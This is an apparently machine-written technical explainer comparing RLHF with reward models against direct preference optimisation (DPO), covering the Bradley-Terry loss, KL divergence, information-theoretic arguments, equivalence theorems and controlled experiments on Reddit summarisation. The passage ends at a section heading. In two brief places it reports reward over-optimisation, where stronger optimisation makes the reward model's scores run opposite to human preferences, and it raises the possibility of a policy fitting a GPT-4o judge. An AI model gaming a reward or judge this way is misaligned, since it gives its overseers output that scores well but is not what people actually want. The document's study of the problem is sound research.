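# Why training a reward model first can beat fitting preferences directly

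## Two ways to train a language model on preferences

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. There are two main ways to do this. Direct fitting adjusts the model's own probabilities until they match the recorded choices. Two-stage training first fits a separate scoring network, the reward model, to those choices. It then uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Two-stage training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is slower and more expensive than direct fitting, but it often produces a better model.

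### One forum post, two summaries

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Many later studies reuse these comparisons. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is the next day. He and the girl, whom he met at a festival, will cycle to the beach.

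The post is the prompt, the text the model receives. A summary is a completion, the text the model produces in reply. One model's summary, A, starts "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach" and then mentions the writer's nerves. Another model's summary, B, starts "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago" and leaves out the nerves, the bicycles and that this is the writer's first date. Suppose a labeller prefers A. The prompt, the two summaries and the label "A won" make up one item of preference data. Such labels are noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

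A language model writes a completion one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole completion y given a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log π(y | x) is the sum of their log-probabilities. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as this distribution over completions.

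Both kinds of preference training start from a model that has already been trained in two stages. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate examples of good output, here summaries that the posters wrote themselves. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference policy, and the policy in training should not stray too far from it.

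### From choices to scores

To learn from "A won", a training procedure needs some rule that connects choices with quality. Most work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank teams in tournaments. It gives every completion a score r, the reward, and sets

```
P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ),     where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries. A one-word change to a summary about an old crush raised the reward by 0.64, which corresponds to a 65% chance that a labeller prefers the new version. An edit to a summary about a tarantula and a smashed phone lowered the reward by 0.64, which corresponds to only a 35% chance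 that a labeller prefers the improved version.

The preference probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every completion of one prompt leaves them unchanged, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

Fitting a reward model means choosing r so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising

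```
loss = − average of log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )
```

over all the pairs in the data, with A always standing for the preferred completion. This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show in a few lines. Let φ(x, y) be the list of numbers that a network computes from a prompt and a completion, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, η·φ(x, y). The difference between two rewards is then η·[φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)]. Applying the sigmoid to a weighted sum of inputs is exactly what logistic regression does, and the inputs here are differences between features. In practice training also changes the network underneath, so the features shift along with the weights, but the loss stays the same.

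The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all labellers share a single scale of quality. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider this unreasonable for data pooled from many people, though they keep the assumption for most of their analysis. Direct fitting and two-stage training both usually make this assumption, so it is not an obvious explanation for the difference between them.

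### Two-stage training

In outline, the procedure of Stiennon and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Labellers compare pairs of completions, which come from several sources: the current policy, the supervised model, the human-written summaries and various baselines.
2. Developers take a copy of the supervised model and add a linear layer that outputs a single number. They train this network on the Bradley-Terry loss. It is now the reward model.
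3. The policy, which also starts as the supervised model, writes completions for a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished completion. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes high-scoring completions a little more probable and low-scoring ones a little less. This repeats many times, always on fresh samples.

The third step aims to maximise

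```
average of r(x, y)  −  β · KL(π ‖ ref)
```

where the completions y come from the policy π itself, "ref" is the reference policy, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The constant β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for charging that price. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the completions similar to those on which the reward model had its training. The second reason is a serious one. With a weaker penalty the summaries improved at first, but under stronger optimisation people liked them less and less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. The procedure is also costly: reinforcement learning on their model with 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days.

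### KL divergence in both directions

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), compares two probability distributions. It is the average, over samples drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each sample's probability under P to its probability under Q. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average depends on which distribution supplies the samples.

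Suppose a target distribution gives summaries A and B a probability of 50% each, while a model gives A 99% and B 1%. Forward KL is an average over samples from the target. Half of those samples are B, to which the model gives almost no probability, so the divergence is large, at 1.61. Reverse KL is an average over samples from the model. Nearly all of those are A, which is likely under the target, so the divergence is only 0.64. If the model drops B, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL rises only to 0.69. Minimising forward KL therefore pushes a model to cover everything in the data, whereas a model that minimises reverse KL can settle on part of the target, provided it avoids what the target makes improbable.

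Preference training uses both directions of KL divergence. As Swamy and colleagues explain, making the recorded choices as probable as possible minimises the forward KL from the data to the model. The penalty in two-stage training is a reverse KL because the samples come from the policy.

### Direct fitting and the DPO loss

The best-known method of direct fitting is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They begin from the objective of two-stage training, reward minus β times the KL penalty, whose exact solution has a known formula:

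```
π*(y | x) = ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

This is the soft-optimal policy. It takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each completion by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible completion. But the formula also works backwards, from a policy to the reward for which that policy is optimal:

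```
r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)
```

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt. A and B share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. Put what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, and the reward model has dropped out:

```
DPO loss = − average of log σ( β · log[ π(A | x) / ref(A | x) ]
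                             − β · log[ π(B | x) / ref(B | x) ] )
```

x is the prompt, A the preferred completion and B the rejected one. π is the policy in training, ref is the frozen reference policy, and σ is the sigmoid. β is the same constant as before, and the average is over the pairs in the preference data. At the start of training, π equals ref, so both logarithms are zero and the implied probability that A is preferred to B is 0.5. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the first-date summary and halves that of the other summary. With β at 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the implied probability rises to two thirds.

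Each update makes A more probable and B less probable, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. That weighting seems to matter, because a method that raised the probability of preferred summaries and lowered that of rejected ones without it produced a model that wrote "when" over and over.

DPO needs no sampling during training and no second network to score the samples. In one of its first tests, on Reddit summarization, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for PPO's.

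### Explicit and implicit reward models

In the DPO derivation, every policy is optimal for some reward, so every policy is also a reward model, and anyone can compute its scores. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an implicit reward model, and call a reward model with an added linear layer an explicit reward model.

| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
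|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Supervised model | Supervised model |
| Data | Preference pairs | Preference pairs |
| Loss | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry |
| Source of the score | A linear layer on the network's final internal state | The completion's log-probability relative to the reference policy, times β |
| Able to write text | No | Yes |

The only real difference is where the score comes from. The network encodes the text it has read as a list of numbers called a hidden representation. In Mistral 7B, for example, the list has 4,096 numbers. An explicit reward model multiplies each number in the representation of the prompt and whole completion by a weight, then adds up the results to get the score. An implicit reward model converts the representation before each completion token into next-token probabilities, then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities for the tokens that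 actually occur.

Swamy and colleagues call an explicit reward model a global reward model. Their local reward model is a policy's log-probability, without comparison to a reference policy. The accuracy of any of these reward models is the share of pairs held back from training in which the preferred completion gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

### Online DPO and best-of-N

Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of completions, many of which other models or people wrote, and the policy never gets feedback on its own text. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) addressed this with online DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each step, the policy writes two completions, an annotator picks the better one, and the DPO loss is applied to that new pair. Human raters preferred online DPO's summaries in 64% of comparisons and ordinary DPO's in 8%, with ties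 in the rest. This result is unsurprising because the annotator was a much larger language model than the policy and could supply knowledge that the preference data lacked.

In the experiments that matter most for what follows, a reward model is used in place of an annotator. Swamy and colleagues sample 25 completions per prompt from the policy, rank them with the reward model, and form a new pair with the top completion as preferred and the bottom one as rejected. This is still two-stage training, but it uses the DPO loss instead of PPO. That makes the comparison cleaner, because ordinary and online DPO can share every setting except the pairs they train on.

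Best-of-N uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy writes N completions, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Every request therefore takes N times as much compute, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 samples. The method has a great advantage for research because reinforcement learning cannot be the cause of a poor result. It also moves only a limited distance from the original policy, with a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 2.3 for 25 samples and 3.9 for 128.

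When the annotator is a reward model fitted to the original preference data, new human labels can't explain the success of online DPO, because the policy's new completions receive none. Everything the reward model adds to the supervised model comes from the same comparisons that direct fitting could have used. Even so, two-stage training often beats direct fitting, including in tests where Swamy and colleagues gave both methods the same starting network, data and optimiser. Developers also seem to prefer it, since Swamy and colleagues found that almost all of the most capable models of the time used two-stage training. It is hard to see what training a reward model first could be contributing.

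## The argument that a reward model cannot help

There are two arguments that training a reward model first should not help. The first, from information theory, is that once the labellers have finished, no processing of their labels can add information about their preferences. The second is a pair of theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, training a reward model first and fitting preferences directly produce the same policy. The theorems are the stronger argument, because the information-theoretic one could hold even if either method produced a better policy than the other.

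### The data processing inequality

The mutual information I(X; Y) is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose two summaries are equally likely to be the better one, and a labeller picks the better one 80% of the time. The label carries 0.28 bits of information about which summary is better. A reward model trained on such labels might reproduce them 90% of the time. It would rank the better summary first only 74% of the time, and its ranking would carry 0.17 bits. Running the reward model on the same pair a thousand times doesn't help, because it gives the same ranking every time.

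The data processing inequality is the general rule. Suppose Y depends on X, and some procedure produces Z from Y alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers. Then

```
X → Y → Z      implies      I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)
```

The proof writes the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

```
I(X; Y, Z)  =  I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)
            =  I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)
```

I(X; Z | Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. It is zero because Z came from Y and random numbers unrelated to X. I(X; Y | Z) cannot be negative, so I(X; Y) is at least as large as I(X; Z).

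Two-stage training, to which Swamy and colleagues apply the inequality, is a longer chain of the same kind. Let W stand for people's preferences, D for the preference data, r for the reward model, S for the policy's samples with the reward model's labels on them, and π for the final policy:

```
W  →  D  →  r  →  S  →  π

I(W; D)  ≥  I(W; r)  ≥  I(W; S)  ≥  I(W; π)
```

The starting model complicates this a little because its pretraining text is full of evidence about what people like, and it affects every step after the data. The reward model is a modified copy of it, and the samples come from it. Measuring all the information above conditional on the starting model solves this, because it counts only what each step adds. Direct fitting uses the same starting model, so neither route gains an advantage from it. In some experiments, online DPO starts from a policy that direct fitting has already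 produced. The samples then also depend on D through that policy, so they may contain more information than the reward model does, but still no more than D.

The argument applies only to a closed pipeline, which *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) defines as one where the dataset is the only link between the training procedure and the source. Random numbers inside a closed pipeline can change how training explores, but they add no information about the source. A verifier, an environment or any other outside signal that correlates with the source opens the pipeline. Guo and colleagues' version of online DPO was open because a much larger language model did the labelling. A pipeline is also open if the developer buys fresh human labels for the current policy's completions or builds the reward model from a different pretrained network. In all these cases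 an improvement could come from the outside signal, so it is puzzling only when there is a fixed set of labels and a single starting model.

A parallel result concerns Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine an unknown number. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves that a synthetic sample carries no more Fisher information about a parameter than the real sample it was derived from. Suppose A beats B in 80 of 100 human comparisons. A's fitted lead over B is 1.39 points, with a standard error of 0.25. A reward model fitted to those comparisons can produce a million more labels for the pair, 80% of them for A. An analyst who mistook them for human labels would calculate a standard error of 0.0025, but the real uncertainty would still be 0.25.

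Samples without labels are even less useful. A method called SPIN treats a human-written answer as the preferred completion and the policy's own sample as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that with a linear loss, the policy's own samples contribute nothing to SPIN's average update, so the method reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This is because the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the policy's own samples, equals the gradient of the sum of all completions' probabilities. That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero.

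Another usual justification for reinforcement learning is that a learner who acts in the world sees the consequences and learns to recover from mistakes. This justification is weak here because a language model writing a summary gets no response from an environment and cannot delete a token once it has written it. Given the reward model and unlimited computing time, a developer could even calculate the optimal policy without drawing any samples, by working backwards from the last token to the first.

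### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality does not show that two-stage training cannot beat direct fitting. Direct fitting is also a chain, from D straight to a policy. Neither method's final policy can contain more information than D, but the inequality does not compare the two policies with each other. Direct fitting avoids losing information at the intermediate steps, but it may still not use everything in D.

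Fano's inequality turns a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. Suppose people's taste is one of 1,024 equally likely kinds, so that identifying it takes 10 bits, and the preference data carry only 4 bits about it. Any procedure must then name the wrong kind at least half the time. This limit is the same for both routes, but one might be wrong 55% of the time and the other 90%, and the inequality doesn't predict which. Mutual information is also the wrong measure of a policy, because a network could memorise the entire dataset, and so keep all the information, while still writing terrible summaries.

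Processing can also add an assumption that the data lack. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task where this provably helps. The policy writes two tokens, and the first token's contribution to the reward depends on only k of its d features. A reward model limited to k features can recover the reward from n comparisons with an error of order k·log(d)/n, while direct fitting has an error of order d/n. Direct fitting cannot exploit the sparsity, because a good policy's probabilities for the first token must also account for which second tokens are likely to follow and how good they are. This depends on the starting model and generally involves all d features.

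The theorem shows that an advantage is possible, but it is weak evidence that real systems have one. Earlier work cited by Shi and colleagues found that 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. With 4,096 features, the size of a hidden representation in Mistral 7B, k·log(d) would then be 35% to 62% of d, ignoring constants, which is a useful saving but not a dramatic one. The proof that direct fitting must do so badly applies only when n is around d² or larger. At that size, this means about 17 million comparisons, whereas Stiennon and colleagues collected fewer than 65,000. Even when n is around d² or larger, the guarantee for the computationally practical way of finding the k features, an error of order √(k·log(d)/n), is no better than d/n. Developers also do not normally restrict a reward model to a few features, so something similar would happen in practice only if ordinary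 training favoured simple rewards on its own, as Swamy and colleagues suppose.

The inequality also takes no account of computing time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use:

```
H_V(Y | X)  =  lowest average of −log f(y | x) that any f in V achieves
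I_V(X → Y)  =  H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)
```

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that do not see X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality can fail. Let X be two coin tosses and let Y record whether they match. The tosses determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is one bit. But logistic regression on the two tosses predicts Y no better than chance, so the tosses carry no usable information for an observer limited to that method. If someone first computes whether the tosses match and supplies that as the input, the same observer gets the full bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle the encrypted text determines the plain text, so both carry equal mutual information about any question. But the encrypted text is almost useless to a language-processing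 system until it is decrypted.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) extends this idea to observers with limited running time. Among programs that finish within the time limit, the best one gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program's length and the extra bits it needs to specify the data. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure such an observer can extract. The extra bits are the data's time-bounded entropy, which looks like noise to that observer. Both can grow through computation alone. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that contains nothing new in Shannon's sense, but almost every bit of the string is unpredictable to an observer with limited time.

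That kind of growth is useless, so it matters what the computation does. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 black or white cells after 48 steps of a fixed rule. They compared three rules whose programs are nearly identical and take the same amount of compute to run. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result almost perfectly, and there was little structure to extract. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the output looked random. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the models picked up a lot of structure.

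Finzi and colleagues also mention AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess without learning from human games. All of its knowledge follows from the rules of chess and a short training program, yet it clearly learned something. Two-stage training might benefit in a similar way if an optimiser with limited compute can get more from many labelled samples than from the original pairs. Swamy and colleagues compare these redundant samples to extra numbers in a Sudoku, which make the puzzle easier even when the numbers already there determine the solution.

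This removes the supposed impossibility, but it doesn't show that training a reward model first helps. The rules of chess gave AlphaZero a correct result for every new game, and decryption recovers the true message. But a reward model's labels on new completions are guesses, some of them wrong, and more computation can make a policy fit the wrong ones more closely. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they optimised summaries too hard. Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the extracted structure is relevant to a particular task.

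### Reinforcement learning as a projection

The equivalence theorems are about the policies themselves, so they avoid the problem of comparing two chains. Swamy and colleagues begin with a simplified second stage, in which β is 1 and an entropy bonus replaces the penalty for leaving the reference policy:

```
maximise    average of r(x, y)  +  H(π)
```

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(y | x). It is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. Without this term, the best policy would always produce the highest-scoring completion.

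If every probability distribution were available, the solution would be

```
p(y | x) = exp( r(x, y) ) / Z(x)
```

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(r(x, y)) over all completions of the prompt. This is the earlier formula for the soft-optimal policy with β set to 1 and the reference policy left out. A real network can represent only some distributions. Call the set of policies it can represent Π. Lemma 2.1 of Swamy and colleagues covers this case: the best policy in Π is the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence to p. The proof takes three lines.

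```
KL(π ‖ p) = average of [ log π(y | x) − log p(y | x) ]
          = average of [ log π(y | x) − r(x, y) + log Z(x) ]
          = average of log Z(x)  −  [ average of r(x, y) + H(π) ]
```

The first line defines the divergence, the second substitutes the formula for p, and the third collects the terms that make up the objective. Z(x) depends on the reward and the prompt but not on π, so any change to π that raises the objective lowers the divergence by the same amount. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore finds the policy in Π closest to p in reverse KL, which is called a reverse-KL projection of p onto Π. If Π contains p, the divergence can reach zero and the projection is p itself.

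Suppose a prompt has three possible completions, A, B and C. In the preference data, A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% win rate means a reward difference of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.386. Only differences matter, so we can set C's reward to 0, which gives B 1.386 and A 2.773. The exponentials of the rewards for A, B and C are 16, 4 and 1, which sum to 21, so the soft-optimal policy generates the three completions with probabilities 0.762, 0.190 and 0.048.

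| Policy | Average reward | Entropy | Objective | KL to soft-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.773 | 0 | 2.773 | 0.272 |
| A, B and C equally often | 1.386 | 1.099 | 2.485 | 0.560 |
| Soft-optimal | 2.377 | 0.668 | 3.045 | 0 |

In each row the last two columns add up to 3.045, which is log Z, since Z = 21. Always writing A earns the highest reward, but the policy loses more in entropy than it gains in reward.

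### Why both routes give the same policy

Direct fitting without a reference policy uses log π(y | x) as the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. Let R(Π) be the set of these reward functions, one for each policy π in Π. Theorem 2.2 of Swamy and colleagues assumes that the explicit reward model can represent exactly the functions in R(Π), apart from a constant added to every reward for the same prompt. The proof has three steps.

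1. Direct fitting minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over R(Π), and reward-model training minimises the same loss, on the same data, over the same set. The best function must be the same. If direct fitting gives a policy π̂, reward-model training gives the reward log π̂.
2. The soft-optimal policy for that reward is exp(log π̂) divided by Z. The exponential undoes the logarithm, which leaves π̂, and Z is 1 because the probabilities of all completions sum to one.
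3. By Lemma 2.1, reinforcement learning returns the policy in Π closest to this one. Since π̂ is itself in Π, reinforcement learning returns π̂.

Going through a reward model therefore means taking the logarithm of a policy and then exponentiating it again. This is an instance of the invariance of maximum likelihood to reparameterisation. For example, estimating a variance and taking its square root gives the same answer as estimating the standard deviation directly.

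In the three-completion example, direct fitting never calculates a reward. With log-probabilities in place of rewards, the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B simplifies to π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). The best fit sets this to 0.8, so A must be four times as probable as B, and in the same way B must be four times as probable as C. The three probabilities are therefore in the ratio 16:4:1, and because they sum to one, they are 0.762, 0.190 and 0.048, the same numbers as before. Their logarithms are −0.272, −1.658 and −3.045, which are the fitted rewards of 2.773, 1.386 and 0 with log 21 subtracted from each.

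The theorem holds even if the dataset is small, the labels are wrong, and the comparisons miss most of what the policy might write. The true reward doesn't have to be in R(Π) either. If the network is too crude to represent people's preferences, both routes end at the same crude policy. If several policies fit the data equally well, both routes have the same set of possible results.

### Adding a reference policy

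In practice, DPO and the usual objective of two-stage training both include a reference policy. With β still at 1, Lemma 2.1 carries over, but the target is now proportional to ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)).

Suppose the reference policy generates A, B and C with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the worst completion is the most likely. Two-stage training multiplies these by 16, 4 and 1 to get 1.6, 1.2 and 0.6, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.471, 0.353 and 0.176. DPO requires the ratio π/ref to be four times as large for A as for B, and four times as large for B as for C. The only probabilities that meet both conditions are the same three.

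Theorem 2.3, the general statement, keeps the assumption that the reward class equals R(Π) and adds a realizability assumption. Π must contain the policies that best fit the data out of all conceivable policies, both with the reference policy in the loss and without it. This is necessary because R(Π) contains functions of the form log π, whereas DPO searches over log π − log ref, and a network that can represent π̂ might be unable to represent π̂ multiplied by ref and rescaled. When Π contains both best-fitting policies, the best DPO policy is the best reference-free policy multiplied by ref and rescaled. The reinforcement learning stage has the same target, so the two routes again lead to the same policy.

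Shi and colleagues don't need the extra condition because they define the match differently. They require the reward class to equal the set of rewards that DPO searches over, with the reference policy already included. The three-step proof then works as before, and the two routes perform equally well even when neither class contains the truth.

### What fails without each assumption

The regularisation strength β must be the same in both routes. In the first version of the example, without a reference policy, suppose two-stage training uses a β of 0.5 while direct fitting stays at 1. Halving β doubles every reward in the exponent, so the ratio changes from 16:4:1 to 256:16:1. Two-stage training now writes A 94% of the time, while direct fitting still writes it 76% of the time. A judge who compared their outputs would prefer two-stage training, although both routes learned the same thing from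 the data. If an experiment tunes β separately for each method, part of the difference it measures may come from β.

The assumption of matching classes is hard to check. Explicit and implicit reward models share an underlying network but calculate their scores differently, so the functions they can represent may differ. Very flexible networks can probably come close to any function of interest either way, which would make the assumption a fair approximation. Shi and colleagues prove that two-stage training can do better if only the reward class contains the truth, and that direct fitting can do better if only the policy class does.

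Realizability matters because without it DPO's result depends on which pairs people compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then picks the closest reward that the policy class can express, giving the most weight to the pairs compared most often. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and it gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. θ starts at zero, so all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising the probability of the first response always lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward.

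Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ to make that response more probable. With β at 5, θ settles near 0.2. The second response's probability falls from 33% to 27%, and the average reward drops to 0.94, even with unlimited and perfectly accurate data. A reward model that can score each response separately recovers the rewards of 1, 2 and 0 from the same lopsided data. Reinforcement learning then moves θ the other way, to about −0.1, and the average reward rises to about 1.03.

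Two-stage training's advantage here also depends on a mismatch, since the reward model has more freedom than the policy. If the reward model's scores had to follow the same pattern as the policy's implicit rewards, with the second response's score always the negative of the first's, it would make the same mistake as DPO, and reinforcement learning would pass that mistake on to the policy. A policy class that is too small therefore puts direct fitting at a disadvantage only when the reward model does not share its limits.

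Exact optimisation is the least realistic assumption, partly because there may be no optimum to reach. Suppose people compared A and B once and A won. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, and it never reaches a minimum. The final policy then depends on when training stops, the step size and which other pairs affect the same weights. Two model classes that represent the same functions can also differ in how easy they are to search. Computing a reward from a policy takes only a logarithm, but finding the best policy for a given reward is a full reinforcement learning problem.

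Even with perfect optimisation, the two routes can produce different policies when many policies fit the data equally well. If the comparisons between B and C are removed from the example, people have never judged C, and every policy that makes A four times as probable as B fits perfectly. One of these policies writes C 1% of the time and another writes it 90% of the time. Theorem 2.2 shows that both routes have the same set of optimal policies, but it does not determine which of them a given training run will find.

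Real preference data are almost entirely like this. For each prompt, people compare perhaps two of a vast number of possible completions, and what happens to the rest depends on how the network generalises from other prompts. An explicit reward model might generalise well to a completion like C while a policy trained on the same labels generalises badly, even if the two classes match. For instance, training might favour simple reward functions, and reinforcement learning would then move towards the policies that are optimal for them. If the reward model and the policy generalise differently, the two routes can end at different policies without contradicting the data processing inequality or the theorems, and in controlled experiments they do.

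## A controlled comparison in which two-stage training still wins

If the equivalence theorems described real training, developers could skip the reward model without losing performance. Swamy and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested this by running both methods on the same preference data from the same starting model. Two-stage training did better by about six percentage points. They also examined several explanations other researchers had offered for such gaps and concluded that none fully explains the result. Some of their tests are much stronger than others, and the main experiment leaves a few differences between the two methods uncontrolled.

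### The design

The task was again Reddit summarisation. The models were the 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. The starting model at each size came from supervised fine-tuning on about 117,000 human-written summaries. The preference data were about 92,900 comparisons from the public release of Stiennon and colleagues' dataset.

Direct fitting was one pass of DPO over those comparisons. For two-stage training, Swamy and colleagues first fitted a reward model, built from the same starting model, in one pass over the same comparisons. They then used it to pick the best and worst of the policy's 25 summaries of each post, and ran one pass of DPO over these new pairs.

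Guo and colleagues' version of online DPO draws fresh samples as the policy changes. Here the policy generated all its samples before the second stage began, which reduced computing time. The second stage was therefore DPO on a fixed dataset, like direct fitting. The DPO loss uses only the order of the two summaries, so the reward model's scores could affect training only by determining that order.

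If anything, the settings favoured direct fitting. In the preprint, Swamy and colleagues report that they spent a lot of time tuning ordinary DPO and reached much higher win rates than earlier work had. They then reused those settings for online DPO.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored each policy by comparing the policy's summaries with human-written ones for 600 held-out posts. The win rates below, in percent, cover three training runs with different random seeds.

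| Preference training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not run |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The cleanest comparison is between one pass of DPO and online DPO, both run from the same starting model with the same number of gradient steps and the same reference policy. Online DPO leads by 6.4 points at the smaller size and 5.9 at the larger. However, two-stage training also uses a pass to train the reward model. Against two passes of DPO, its lead at 1.4B shrinks to 3.9 points.

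The last row is more surprising because the DPO model had already learned from the comparisons, yet a reward model fitted to those same comparisons improved it by another 9.6 points at 1.4B. Extra training alone doesn't explain this, since a second pass of DPO added only 2.5 points.

With 600 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points. Testing every policy on the same posts cancels part of that error when they are compared, so a six-point lead that appears at both model sizes is probably real. The 1.4-point difference between the two online runs at 2.8B could easily be chance. The size of the lead is less certain than its direction, because the preprint reports a lead of 10 to 12 points in an experiment with different amounts of preference data.

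Online DPO might also have learned to produce outputs that GPT-4o in particular rates highly. To check, Swamy and colleagues calculated a score that doesn't depend on a judge. It combines how well a policy fits the preference data with how far it has moved from the reference policy, measured on the policy's own samples. Online DPO improved the DPO model on this score too, so the gain is less likely to be an artefact of the judge. However, the improvement could have come from either part of the score.

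### Are on-policy samples valuable in themselves?

One popular explanation is that feedback on a policy's own answers is more useful than feedback on answers it would rarely write. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) make the best case for it in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and used its judgements as ground truth to relabel public preference datasets for four tasks. In the offline method, they fitted a policy with 770 million parameters directly to the new labels. In the online method, they first fitted a preference model of that size to the new labels, then trained the policy on its own samples, labelled by that model. Both methods used the same loss, which is related to DPO. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally did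 better, and their best results were higher on all four tasks.

Next, Tang and colleagues trained a new policy offline on every pair the online run had generated, with the same labels but in random order. It did little better than ordinary direct fitting, except on a dataset of chatbot conversations. They concluded that the samples need to come from the policy as it changes, although light shuffling did no harm.

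Other results in the same paper limit that conclusion. With a simpler loss that only imitates the better answer in each pair, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. Larger policies also narrowed the difference between shuffled and ordered data on two of three tasks. Constantly updated samples may therefore be necessary only for particular losses and small models. Swamy and colleagues' result fits this, since their online DPO won with samples that all came from the initial policy.

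The paper's argument against on-policy samples rests mostly on the data processing inequality, which does not rule out a benefit for a learner with limited computing time. The main experiment also cannot show whether such samples help, because the new pairs differ from the old ones in the source of both the summaries and the labels.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) come closer to separating the two in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They used a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters and Anthropic's dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced people as both labeller and final judge. They ran online DPO for three rounds, each on a third of the prompts. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and a model fitted to the preference data chose the best and worst.

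| Method | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 |
| Online DPO, implicit reward model chooses | 66.8 |
| Online DPO, explicit reward model chooses | 72.7 |

New samples and repeated rounds added 3.5 points when the labels came from an implicit reward model. Switching to an explicit reward model added 5.9 more. On-policy samples probably help, but the source of the labels mattered more in this experiment. This fits other evidence that explicit reward models rank answers more accurately.

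### Does direct fitting regularise poorly?

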